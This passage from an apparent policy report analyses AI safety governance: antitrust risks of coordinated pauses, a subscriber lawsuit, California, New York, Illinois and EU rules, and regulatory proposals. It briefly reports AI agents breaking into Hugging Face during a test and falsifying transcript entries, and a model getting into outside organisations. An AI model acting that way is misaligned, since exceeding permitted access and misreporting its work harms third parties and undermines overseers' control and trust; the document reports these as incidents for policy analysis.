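| Companies tell one another about attacks and faults in safeguards | Rule of reason, with low risk if they leave out commercial plans |
| Companies tell one another their training schedules and launch dates | Rule of reason, but risky, because it makes secret coordination easier |
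| Companies agree not to train or release models beyond a limit | High risk, and a plaintiff would argue that it is illegal per se |
| Companies ask Congress to limit all of them | Lawful |

The joint limit that OpenAI proposes would be hard to classify. It resembles a standard because it specifies a test and the safeguards a company needs, but it also resembles an output restriction because a company that fails the test has to hold back its product. An analysis in Lawfare, a website on law and national security, called a coordinated pause possibly the industry's most valuable safety measure and also the kind of cooperation most likely to raise antitrust concerns.

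In Pachocki's version, as Kaplan describes it, each company would adopt the common limits individually. That reduces the problem but may not solve it. If five companies discuss a limit in public and then each adopt the same one, a court could infer that they had an agreement.

Past cases give officials and judges reason to be wary. In 1969, the Justice Department sued the large US carmakers for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and the companies settled. That was also an agreement to slow down a technology, and it kept dirtier cars on the road. Companies can also abuse the process of setting standards. In 1980, makers of steel tubing for electrical wires packed a fire safety association's meeting with new members, who narrowly voted to keep plastic tubing out of the association's code. In 1988, the Supreme Court upheld a verdict against one of the steel companies.

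### The engineers who pleaded safety

AI companies would presumably defend a joint limit by saying that it prevents disasters. The Supreme Court considered a similar defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics forbade engineers to discuss fees until a client had chosen one of them. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap and careless designs, which could endanger anyone who used the buildings and bridges.

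The Court rejected this argument without denying that bad engineering is dangerous. Congress chose competition when it passed the Sherman Act, so a defendant cannot justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself does harm. Under the rule of reason, a court looks only at effects on competition. The Court accepted that ethical rules might be lawful if they make competition work better, such as rules against deceiving clients.

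The main argument for pacing closely resembles the engineers' losing argument. Its supporters say that competition makes AI companies neglect safety, which is a claim that competition does harm. The companies could argue that a safety standard improves competition because buyers cannot judge a model's safety for themselves. That might work for ordinary reliability. But antitrust courts generally look for benefits to buyers in the market concerned, and most victims of a catastrophe would not be buyers. Preventing a catastrophe is therefore a weak legal defence, even though it is the companies' best moral reason to cooperate.

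### The lawsuit over the alleged agreement

On September 18, six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in Northern California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. According to Huamani, they claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make subscriptions worth less. Their main evidence is that Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed with Amodei on the day his essay appeared. They also cite the July petition, whose signatories wrote of the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

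The plaintiffs accept that a company may slow down alone, or ask Congress for regulation or an exemption. They object to rivals who "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI could kill everyone if private agreements among profit-seeking companies control its safety.

Three rivals accepted one executive's proposal within hours, and that speed helps the plaintiffs. But endorsing an idea on social media isn't the same as agreeing to carry it out, and Amodei had written that some of the coordination would need government support first. Since 2007, the Supreme Court has required antitrust plaintiffs to plead facts that suggest an actual agreement, and similar behaviour by rivals is not enough. The subscribers would then have to show that they got less for their money, which is hard so soon after an announcement.

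No judge had approved the class or ruled on the claim when the plaintiffs filed the suit. Even a weak case can affect what companies do, because antitrust plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses and a national class of subscribers is very large. In November, Anthropic decided on its own to delay training, which is the kind of restraint these plaintiffs say they accept.

### Washington's response

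According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration was skeptical of the idea. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, said on September 15 that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together. He was concerned that the regulations would keep new competitors out while the exemption let existing ones stop competing. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reported that Ferguson was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic.

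That goes well beyond the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay. A waiver for safety conversations would protect companies that share information about monitoring, but not necessarily an agreement to withhold models, which pacing requires.

Congress was divided, though not simply by party. Before Amodei's essay appeared, senators had at one point secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence policy bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). The effort is associated with Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat. Josh Hawley, also a Republican, told a hearing that "there is no world" in which he would let the most powerful companies in history collaborate under an exemption.

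Two weeks after Ferguson's warning, the White House hosted the signing of the Accord, in which six companies promised to meet regularly and write standards. The president's approval makes a federal lawsuit over those meetings less likely, but it does not make every agreement reached there legal. In 1940, oil companies told the Supreme Court that officials had known of and approved their scheme to prop up petrol prices. The Court answered that only the procedure Congress had set could have given them immunity.

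### Guidance instead of an exemption

The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts whether safety cooperation among AI companies needs special protection. According to its report, *AI & Antitrust* (2026), hardly anyone wanted Congress to write an exemption, and the most common view was that guidance from the antitrust agencies would be enough. The panel was small and anonymous, so its views can't be assumed to represent the profession, but the Chamber says the panelists came from across the political spectrum.

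The experts differed more in their reasons. One thought that a standard-setting organisation could handle the safety problems under existing law. Another warned that industries had often used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. A third feared that if the agencies began to weigh safety against competition, they would soon have to weigh every other social goal too, and doubted that *Professional Engineers* allows such weighing. That expert preferred guidance because an agency can change or withdraw it more easily than Congress can repeal a law. At least one respondent thought that explicit coordination needed an exemption or guidance.

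Several experts mentioned business review letters. A company that wants to cooperate with rivals describes its plan to the Justice Department in advance, and the department replies with a letter saying whether it currently intends to sue. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions. One expert stressed that the answers should be prompt. In 2020 the agencies promised to answer requests about the COVID-19 pandemic within seven days, which suggests they can be quick if they want to.

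This route suits small, well-defined projects. AI companies could ask about a secret common text for measuring perplexity, or about shared rules for isolating test environments. They would probably be less successful with an agreement to withhold models. The department can still change its mind after issuing a letter, and the letter does not bind private plaintiffs such as the four subscribers. Only Congress could firmly protect the companies from that kind of suit.

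Other proposals go further than letters. Lawfare suggested that Congress create safe harbours for safety research, perhaps modelled on the exemption for companies that share information about cyberattacks, or that the agencies announce they will judge good-faith research under the rule of reason. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, worries that fear of an investigation may deter companies even from joint testing that is clearly beneficial. This fear may be somewhat exaggerated for testing, since the Frontier Model Forum's members already share information about weaknesses and threats, but it is much more reasonable for agreements to limit development.

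### Who would gain from a joint limit

Supporters of coordination, including OpenAI, argue that shared rules would keep careful companies from being left behind. OpenAI says that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost". Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who signed the July petition, compared rapid self-improvement to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and said that people must coordinate to slow it down if they want to survive, Axios reported.

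Critics think established companies are writing rules for their own benefit. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption "a ruse", but they also propose a way to structure safety talks until Washington has better leadership.

The charge of keeping out newcomers fits some measures better than others. Expensive audits and licences burden small companies most, as Ferguson fears. A ceiling on capability first affects the leading companies and leaves smaller ones free to catch up. But it can also protect the leaders, because if no rival may release a better model, a company can keep its customers without paying to develop the next generation. In the two-company game, mutual restraint raised each company's profits from 4 to 6. The extra profit makes a promise of restraint easier to keep, but an antitrust official would also expect to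 find it in a cartel.

Motives are hard to prove, so the terms of an agreement are better evidence of its purpose. A limit meant for safety need not mention prices or customers, and it should loosen when the companies meet the safety conditions. Outsiders should also be able to measure and enforce it, because companies that only wanted to protect their profits would prefer to do both themselves. Kaplan's reply raised the possibility of embedded evaluators, but The Rupture Brief found no outside verifier or government overseer in Altman and Brockman's essay. Until OpenAI names one, the critics have a fair point about its proposal.

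Altman is right that companies need no antitrust exemption for much of this work. They can let in evaluators, publish their scores, delay their own models and develop tests together. They would need one for a binding promise among rivals to stop at the same point, and that promise is the part that would change the incentive to race. One of the Chamber's experts thought the major developers had already shown that they lacked the incentive to keep AI safe, and preferred regulation in advance. A limit set by law largely removes the antitrust problem, because companies that obey it have not made an agreement with their rivals. It also binds companies that would never have signed one.

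## What the laws in force require and where they fall short

The main laws on catastrophic AI risk mostly require a developer to write down how it manages the risk, follow what it wrote, and report serious incidents to the authorities. None of them limits how capable a model may become. Four such laws had been enacted by December 2026, but only two had taken effect. California's SB 53 had applied since January, and the EU had been able to enforce the AI Act's duties for the most advanced models since August. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027.

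### Four laws side by side

The three state laws share most of their wording (GovBuddy, *SB 53*, 2025; New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026; Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). The EU's duties apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", its term for the most advanced models. The risks include weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but also harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*).

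| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; the heavier duties start above $500 million in yearly revenue | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | The same thresholds as California | Providers of models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10^25 operations |
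| What the company publishes | A safety framework, and a report on each new model with summaries of its risk assessments | The same | The same, plus a summary of each audit and a redacted copy | Summaries where needed to reduce risk; the full documents go to the EU's AI Office |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
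| Audits | None | None | Every year from 2028 | Outside evaluation under the Code, with exceptions |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | The same as New York | €15 million or 3% of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher; withdrawal from the market |
| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audits a year later | Duties August 2, 2025; enforcement August 2, 2026 |

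The state penalties apply only to large developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must also report incidents, but these penalty sections set no fine for failing to do so. The threshold of 10^26 operations leaves another gap, because a company that trains efficiently can build a leading model with fewer.

The Code of Practice explains how a company can meet the AI Act's broadly worded duties. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act, so the Code is a form of co-regulation. Most of the relevant providers have signed, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. In 2025, Meta refused to sign and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. For models that were on the EU market before August 2025, companies have until August 2027 to comply,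 according to the guide ComplianceHub.Wiki.

The bill that New York's legislature first passed was much stricter than the final law. It forbade a company to release a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Fines ran up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", and lawmakers agreed to bring it closer to California's law, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine explained in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). They removed the ban and cut the fines by 90%. California's legislators had also cut their maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, the California Assembly analysis shows.

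New York's law kept some features that California's lacks. Large developers have to register with a new office in the state's financial regulator and pay its running costs. The office can also add reporting duties by regulation, without a new law.

### Which promises became duties

SB 53 requires companies to publish and follow a safety framework, and it lets a public authority punish those that break their promises, which the Seoul commitments did not. The duty may also make companies promise less. SaferAI's graders gave more credit for "we will" than for "we may consider", but company lawyers now have a good reason to prefer "we may consider".

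The state laws require a company's framework to describe the "thresholds used by the large frontier developer", but they let the company decide how strict those thresholds are. The company can also weaken them later and has 30 days to publish the change, so the public may be reading a framework that was replaced up to a month earlier. SB 53 was in force when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and the law permits such a change even in the framework it requires.

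A company could also keep two documents, a modest framework to comply with the law and a separate, more ambitious policy. The state could fine the company for breaking the framework, but it could take action over the policy only if the company made a materially false or misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt.

None of the three state laws has an equivalent of the Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguard can keep its risks tolerable. The EU comes closer. Signatories of the Code also define their own levels of acceptable risk, but the AI Office can evaluate a model itself, require stronger safeguards, or restrict or recall the model. EU officials can therefore object to a weak threshold, whereas California officials can only check that the company followed it.

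Outside evaluation is the other major voluntary practice. California and New York only require a company to describe how it uses third parties. Illinois is the first state to require a yearly independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit requirement as part of a broader move from self-reported compliance to verification.

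The Illinois auditor gets access to unredacted documents. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. But the company still chooses and pays the auditor, as the polluting plants in Gujarat did before the experiment there, and nobody has to repeat a sample of the auditor's checks. The audit section entitles state officials only to a redacted copy of the report. The auditor mainly checks whether the company did what the law and its own framework require, so a company with a lax framework can pass.

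California and Illinois protect employees who report dangers, if their job involves assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents. In California, once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. This protection covers reports to the Attorney General, federal authorities, and certain managers and colleagues, but it does not mention outside evaluators. Tomek Korbak, one of the three researchers whom OpenAI fired, said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR. SB 53's new section would not clearly protect such communication.

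### Whether the summer's break-ins counted

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while SB 53 was in force, so the incident is a good test of the law's reporting duty. The statute defines four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone steals, changes or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
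- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception don't count.

Nobody was hurt and the damage was far below the statute's $1 billion threshold for a catastrophe, so the first three categories do not apply. The fourth is arguable. METR found that some agents had falsified entries in their transcripts, and OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception. But OpenAI could reply that small false entries did not show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An earlier draft of SB 53 was broader, but legislators limited some categories to incidents that cause harm. The change spares companies from reporting trivial events, but it also excludes many near misses, the kind of event from which aviation learned so much.

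Outsiders can't easily find out whether OpenAI filed a report, because incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. The state's Office of Emergency Services has to produce anonymised summaries from January 2027.

The EU's AI Act may not cover the agents' escape, which happened during a test, because it largely exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such cases, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). A company could argue that the incident was part of research. The Commission could answer that a provider with models on the EU market has to manage systemic risk throughout development. SB 53 is clearer because it requires a company's framework to cover the risks of using a model internally, including the risk that the model gets around oversight.

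### Enforcement so far

According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, three weeks after its powers took effect, with additional questions for providers of models with systemic risk. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reported that some developers got none because they had already been in close dialogue with the Commission.

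In October, the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, disclosed requests to OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the attack on Hugging Face and the Anthropic model that got into three outside organisations. The AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Euronews, as cited in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The law has a small advantage here, because the AI Office can write its own questions and fine a company that refuses to answer, whereas METR had to keep to the seven questions it had agreed with OpenAI.

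By December 6, the Commission was assessing the replies, and Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues and use its stronger powers only if these fail, much as Braithwaite's pyramid recommends. Civil society groups have urged EU leaders to back full enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, published by the Future of Life Institute).

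### What the federal order leaves to the companies

The US federal government relies on an executive order that Trump signed on June 2, 2026. He had backed away from signing one in May over concerns about regulation, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) traced the administration's new interest in safety largely to Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Anthropic limited that model's release in April because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

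The order directs federal agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The National Security Agency runs the tests, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

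All of this is optional for the developer. Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* points out that the order does not require safety testing or give the government power to stop a release. Under one clause, nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or approval. The classified test covers only cyberattacks. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a federal centre, CAISI, also tests some models for biological and chemical dangers, but under voluntary agreements with the developers.

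The review could still be useful because intelligence agencies know about attacks that no company has seen, and 30 days may be enough to fix flaws in the most important software before a new model's users can exploit them. Voluntary standards can also become hard to refuse. A security executive quoted by CPO Magazine said they "gain teeth" once customers, insurers and government buyers expect them. Such expectations give a developer that sells to federal agencies a reason to take part, but much less reason to delay a model after a worrying result.

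### What a $1 million fine is worth

Suppose a company with $500 million in yearly revenue, the minimum for a large developer, can finish a safety test only by delaying a model for a month. A first fine of $1 million would be 0.2% of its yearly revenue, while the delay could put a month's revenue, about $42 million, at stake.

The delay would usually cost less, because the company can keep selling its older models. But skipping the test still saves the company money if the delay would cost more than 2.4% of the month's revenue, even if the company is certain to pay the fine. If the state detects only one breach in four, the expected fine is $250,000, and the break-even point falls to 0.6%.

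| | $500 million in yearly revenue | $10 billion in yearly revenue |
|---|---|---|
| First state fine as a share of yearly revenue | 0.2% | 0.01% |
| Time needed to earn $1 million | 17.5 hours | 53 minutes |
| One month's revenue | $42 million | $833 million |
| 3% of yearly revenue, the EU's percentage limit | $15 million | $300 million |

The state fines matter less as a company grows, while the EU's maximum rises with revenue. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes that the EU maximum is 3% of annual revenue (about 11 days' worth) or €15 million, whichever is higher, so small providers face a proportionally larger risk. New York's penalty for failing to register is especially weak, at $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year.

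A company that breaks these laws risks more than a fine. A state lawsuit would make its safety failure national news, and it could then lose customers and recruits, or get a lower price for its shares if it was about to go public. New York and Illinois do not let private citizens sue under their laws, but all three states leave other legal claims intact. An investor who relied on a false safety statement could still sue for fraud, and a victim might use the company's breach of its safety framework as evidence of negligence.

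Orders to stop offering a model can cost a company far more than fines. If the company with $10 billion in revenue earns a fifth of it in the EU, each month off that market could cost it about $167 million, so a two-month withdrawal would cost more than the largest EU fine. The penalty sections of the three state laws don't authorize such orders. New York and Illinois forbid large developers to operate a frontier model without registering, but a company can register no matter how dangerous its model is.

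### Objections to relying on the state

Law changes more slowly than AI models do. Illinois enacted its audit requirement in July 2026, but the first audits can't begin until 2028, by which time developers may have replaced their models several times. California's definitions stay fixed until legislators change them. New York's rulemaking power partly addresses this problem, and the EU can update its Code without amending the AI Act. A rule that is slow to change can also remain useful if it covers conduct that differs little from one model to the next, such as reporting an incident within 72 hours.

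Regulators also lack experts. The EU unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when its powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). California sends incident reports to an office that mainly handles emergencies such as fires and earthquakes. More funding could partly fix this. Fortune (2026) reported that the EU was expanding its AI Office, and New York and Illinois will charge large developers for supervision. The fees won't make officials as knowledgeable as the people who train the models, but they could pay for enough specialists to notice a bad safety argument, which is easier than building the model.

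The companies also hold nearly all the relevant data. Before August 2026, the EU had to rely on them to share it voluntarily. IAPP reported that Anthropic declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament about Mythos, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice, and that a Commission spokesman promised to secure access to the model, if needed, once the new powers began. The AI Office can now demand documents, and Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls this power the foundation of the whole system. The US states get less information. Companies give them summaries and incident reports, and may redact trade secrets from what they publish, but must describe what they removed and keep the original for five years.

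The risk of political reversal is probably a better argument against executive orders than against law in general. In January 2025, President Trump revoked President Biden's order imposing testing and reporting requirements, according to the law firm Linklaters. Seventeen months later, he signed his own order on reviewing models before release. A president can issue or revoke an order alone, but repealing a statute takes a legislature. Voluntary promises are no more stable, since the companies have weakened their pledges to pause.

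State laws may also clash with federal policy. The White House ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to cut federal broadband funding to states that passed them. In March 2026, it asked Congress to override burdensome state laws, but as of June this had not become law, according to CPO Magazine. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so the state laws stand unless Congress or a court acts. California's law lets companies follow an equivalent federal incident-reporting rule instead of its own, if the state has approved that rule.

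Levi and colleagues warn companies about a growing patchwork of state laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes nearly the opposite, that the three states have in effect created a national standard. The second view seems more accurate for frontier developers. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that California and New York require identical frameworks, and a company that reports within 72 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline.

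Foreign developers are harder to regulate. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* explains that the EU's rules apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based. New York's law similarly covers models that operate in the state. Regulators can use access to a rich market to influence a Chinese or American developer. They have little influence over a company that doesn't need that market, and they can't inspect a data centre in another country without help from that country's government. Once a foreign company has published a model's weights, a recall can't retrieve the copies. Industry agreements also have limited reach abroad. Alibaba and DeepSeek never signed the Seoul commitments, and the six companies that signed the Accord are all American.

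### Law and industry-led measures on the five tests

| Test | Company frameworks and the Accord | The three state laws | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Companies that choose to join | Developers above the computing threshold, with fines only for the large ones | Anyone offering the most advanced models in the EU |
| Precision | Each company sets its thresholds | Exact deadlines, but each company sets its thresholds | Each company sets its thresholds, and officials can demand stronger safeguards |
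| Verification | Evaluators whom the company invites | Whistleblowers, and audits in Illinois from 2028 | Officials can demand documents and access to models |
| Penalty for breach | Mainly lost reputation | Up to $1 million or $3 million per violation | Up to 3% of turnover, or removal from the market |
| Speed of revision | Days or weeks | Usually a new law, though New York can add reporting duties by regulation | Years for the Act, less for the Code |

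The laws do better than industry-led measures on coverage and penalties, but the industry-led measures are faster. In the United States the two are about equally precise, because the state laws set deadlines for companies to report but don't define the level of danger at which they must act.

It is harder to judge whether self-regulation or state regulation does better on verification. Anthropic gave METR more access than any of the three state laws gives a public official, but METR needed the company's invitation. The AI Office doesn't need an invitation, but it has to examine several companies with a small staff, and nearly five months after the attack on Hugging Face it was still assessing OpenAI's written answers.

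## Proposals for combining industry rules with state power

Most people who design new ways to regulate AI want to combine the companies' knowledge with the state's power to punish, though they disagree about who should write the rules. Some influential people in Washington think the state needs little new power.

### The case for leaving safety to the companies

In September 2026, a reporter asked President Trump whether the AI industry should slow down or face regulation. He accepted that some regulation was necessary but gave no details, and worried more about losing the US lead over China (Superville and Tang 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). The next day he said all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*). After the companies signed the Accord, he said they "understand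 that they have to self-police" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, argues that each company writes and checks its own rules and has good reason to be careful because customers can leave and victims can sue. He told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they wished, but to stop asking for an antitrust waiver or for an approval process that would override product liability (Constantin 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). The complaint about liability doesn't match Anthropic's published position, because Anthropic had written in June that obeying a federal regime should not give a company immunity under state law (Anthropic 2026, *Advanced AI Framework*).

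Sacks told Bloomberg that transparency and audit standards would be a good idea if the auditors were truly independent of the AI companies, according to 凤凰网's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026). He mainly objects to an agency that approves models, which he called "a DMV for AI", after the state offices that license American drivers. In his view, models would wait in long queues, China would accept no such constraint, and Anthropic would gain from rules that only it could easily meet. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, answered that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules. That is a fair reply about competition but a weaker one about queues, because an inspector can check a kitchen in an afternoon, while nobody knows how long a proper test of a frontier model should take.

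Sacks relies heavily on liability, which is weakest for catastrophes because a company cannot pay more than it owns. Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, agrees that AI companies should pay for the damage they cause but denies that this is an argument against regulation. He quotes the investor Mark Cuban, who pointed out that someone would have to pass new liability laws for AI or work out how to apply existing ones.

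Under strict liability, a company is liable for harm even if it took care. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, warns that this could curtail open-source development and push AI companies into their customers' businesses. The EU's strict liability rules will cover standalone software from December 9, 2026. This will provide some evidence of how companies respond to the risk of ordinary claims, but probably not of whether they take more care to avoid a disaster that would bankrupt them.

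### An industry body with a supervisor

Thomas, a Harvard law student with experience in technology startups and government, proposes that AI companies regulate one another under state supervision. His model is the self-regulatory organization used in US finance, an industry body that writes and enforces rules for its members. The largest is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which more than 3,000 brokerage firms have to join to trade securities. FINRA inspects its members and can fine, suspend or permanently bar them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a public agency, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals, and a firm that loses there can go to a federal court.

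FINRA can change its rules quickly. A minor change takes effect as soon as FINRA publishes it, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse it. A major change needs public comment and the SEC's approval first, which often takes a few months.

Thomas proposes that Congress create a similar supervising agency for AI and turn the Frontier Model Forum into the industry body. Every company above certain levels of computing power, revenue or research spending would have to join and would have a seat on the board, alongside independent directors whom the agency approves. Researchers from the companies would help write the technical rules, and members' fees would let the body pay market salaries. A company that broke the rules could face a fine, the suspension of its model or, in an extreme case, closure. Being careful would no longer put a company at a disadvantage, because all its rivals would bear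 the same costs. The statute would also protect the companies' cooperation from antitrust claims.

About a dozen powerful companies would then write one another's rules, and they might agree to be lenient with one another. Something similar happened in finance. In 1994, two economists noticed that dealers on the Nasdaq stock market hardly ever quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide. The dealers' own self-regulatory organization had not stopped this practice. The SEC responded by requiring the organization to have a more varied board, including seats for the public.

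Thomas replies that capture threatens every regulator, and that officials can watch a dozen companies more closely than thousands. He also thinks that compliance would cost little compared with the billions that frontier models already cost, so the rules would do little to keep newcomers out. His point about close monitoring is only partly convincing. The economists could catch the Nasdaq dealers because prices were public, whereas AI companies keep most of their test results secret. An AI body would need to give the raw results to its supervisor, and preferably to some outside researchers.

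### Private regulators and liability shields

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets", in which private firms do most of the regulating. The government decides what results it wants and licenses these firms to achieve them, and each AI company must hire one. In the version Thomas describes, a group of experts organised by the government sets mandatory standards, and a company cannot deploy a model until a licensed auditor approves it. Competition should reward auditors who find cheaper or better ways to meet the standards.

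It may also reward leniency, as it did among Gujarat's pollution auditors before the reform there. The government could revoke the licence of an auditor who approved dangerous models, but an auditor might approve careless work for years before a catastrophe exposed it. Thomas adds that officials would have to run their own tests to check the auditors' results, which would duplicate the work.

Officials could avoid most of the duplication by repeating only a random sample of the tests, as in Gujarat. Anthropic's framework suggests that agencies instead rate evaluators for rigour and assign highly rated ones to developers at random, at least when the stakes are high. Either change would make leniency less profitable. But under random assignment companies could not choose their regulators, so private regulators would compete for the government's approval instead of the companies' business.

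Dean Ball, a policy writer who later advised the Trump White House on AI, proposed a voluntary version. The government would certify private bodies that write and enforce safety rules, and companies that joined one would gain protection from some lawsuits. If one member's lapse led the government to decertify the body, every member would lose that protection, so companies would have reason to avoid lax bodies and watch their fellow members. Thomas objects that the plan also allows small, specialised bodies, where there would be little peer pressure. But if all the leading developers belonged to one body, officials might hesitate to punish them all for one company's failure.

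SB 813, a California bill that was pending when Thomas wrote in April 2026, takes a similar approach. A state commission would license "independent verification organizations", and companies that passed their checks could get liability benefits. The companies would have no direct role in setting standards. Thomas considers this a weakness because the companies know the most about the risks, but it would also make capture harder.

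The liability shield is a questionable reward. It is worth most to a company against ordinary claims, where liability already works reasonably well, and little in a catastrophe, because the company could not pay the damages anyway. The public would give up some compensation for ordinary harm in return for precautions against catastrophe. A supporter could answer that courts are slow and unpredictable, and that a clear standard may make companies more careful than a distant lawsuit would. That depends on how strict the private bodies turn out to be, and a company that dislikes their rules can stay out.

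### Compulsory insurance

A government could instead require AI companies to buy insurance, as many governments require drivers to do. The insurer would write safety conditions into the policy and inspect the company. A careless developer would pay higher premiums, and a developer that no insurer would cover could not operate. The main attraction is that an insurer, unlike an auditor, loses its own money if it is too lenient.

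This incentive is weaker when the policy covers less damage. Suppose an insurer covers damage up to $500 million and estimates a 2% chance each year of a disaster that uses up the whole policy. A fair premium is 2% of $500 million, or $10 million. A safeguard that halves the risk saves the developer $5 million a year, which matters little to a company with billions in revenue. With $100 billion of cover, the same safeguard would save the company $1 billion a year.

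Insurers are unlikely to offer that much. According to Thomas, the whole pool of private US nuclear insurers offers policies of only $500 million, less than the $750 million to $2 billion of cover for a single commercial aircraft. A government could insure losses above the private limit and charge each developer according to its risk, but its officials would then need much of the expertise that insurance was supposed to make unnecessary, because they would have to judge how dangerous each model is.

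Cyber insurance shows what private insurers can do without good data. Thomas writes that cyber insurers failed for decades to reduce their customers' risk and succeeded only in the past several years, mainly by requiring well-known precautions such as prompt software updates. Insurers might similarly require AI companies to isolate their test environments properly, but they are less likely to discover which safeguards work for a model more capable than any before it.

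### Amodei's testing regime

Amodei wants the state to do more of the regulating itself. Until 2025 he favoured laws that only made companies disclose their safety practices, because nobody knew exactly how the dangers would appear. In June 2026, after Mythos Preview showed how well a model could attack software, he argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that it was time for binding rules. Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) described the essay as a response to Trump's executive order on voluntary reviews.

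Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft, which need the Federal Aviation Administration's approval. Under his proposal, a government agency, or private testers that it authorises and inspects, would test each model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse a release that posed an unacceptable risk.

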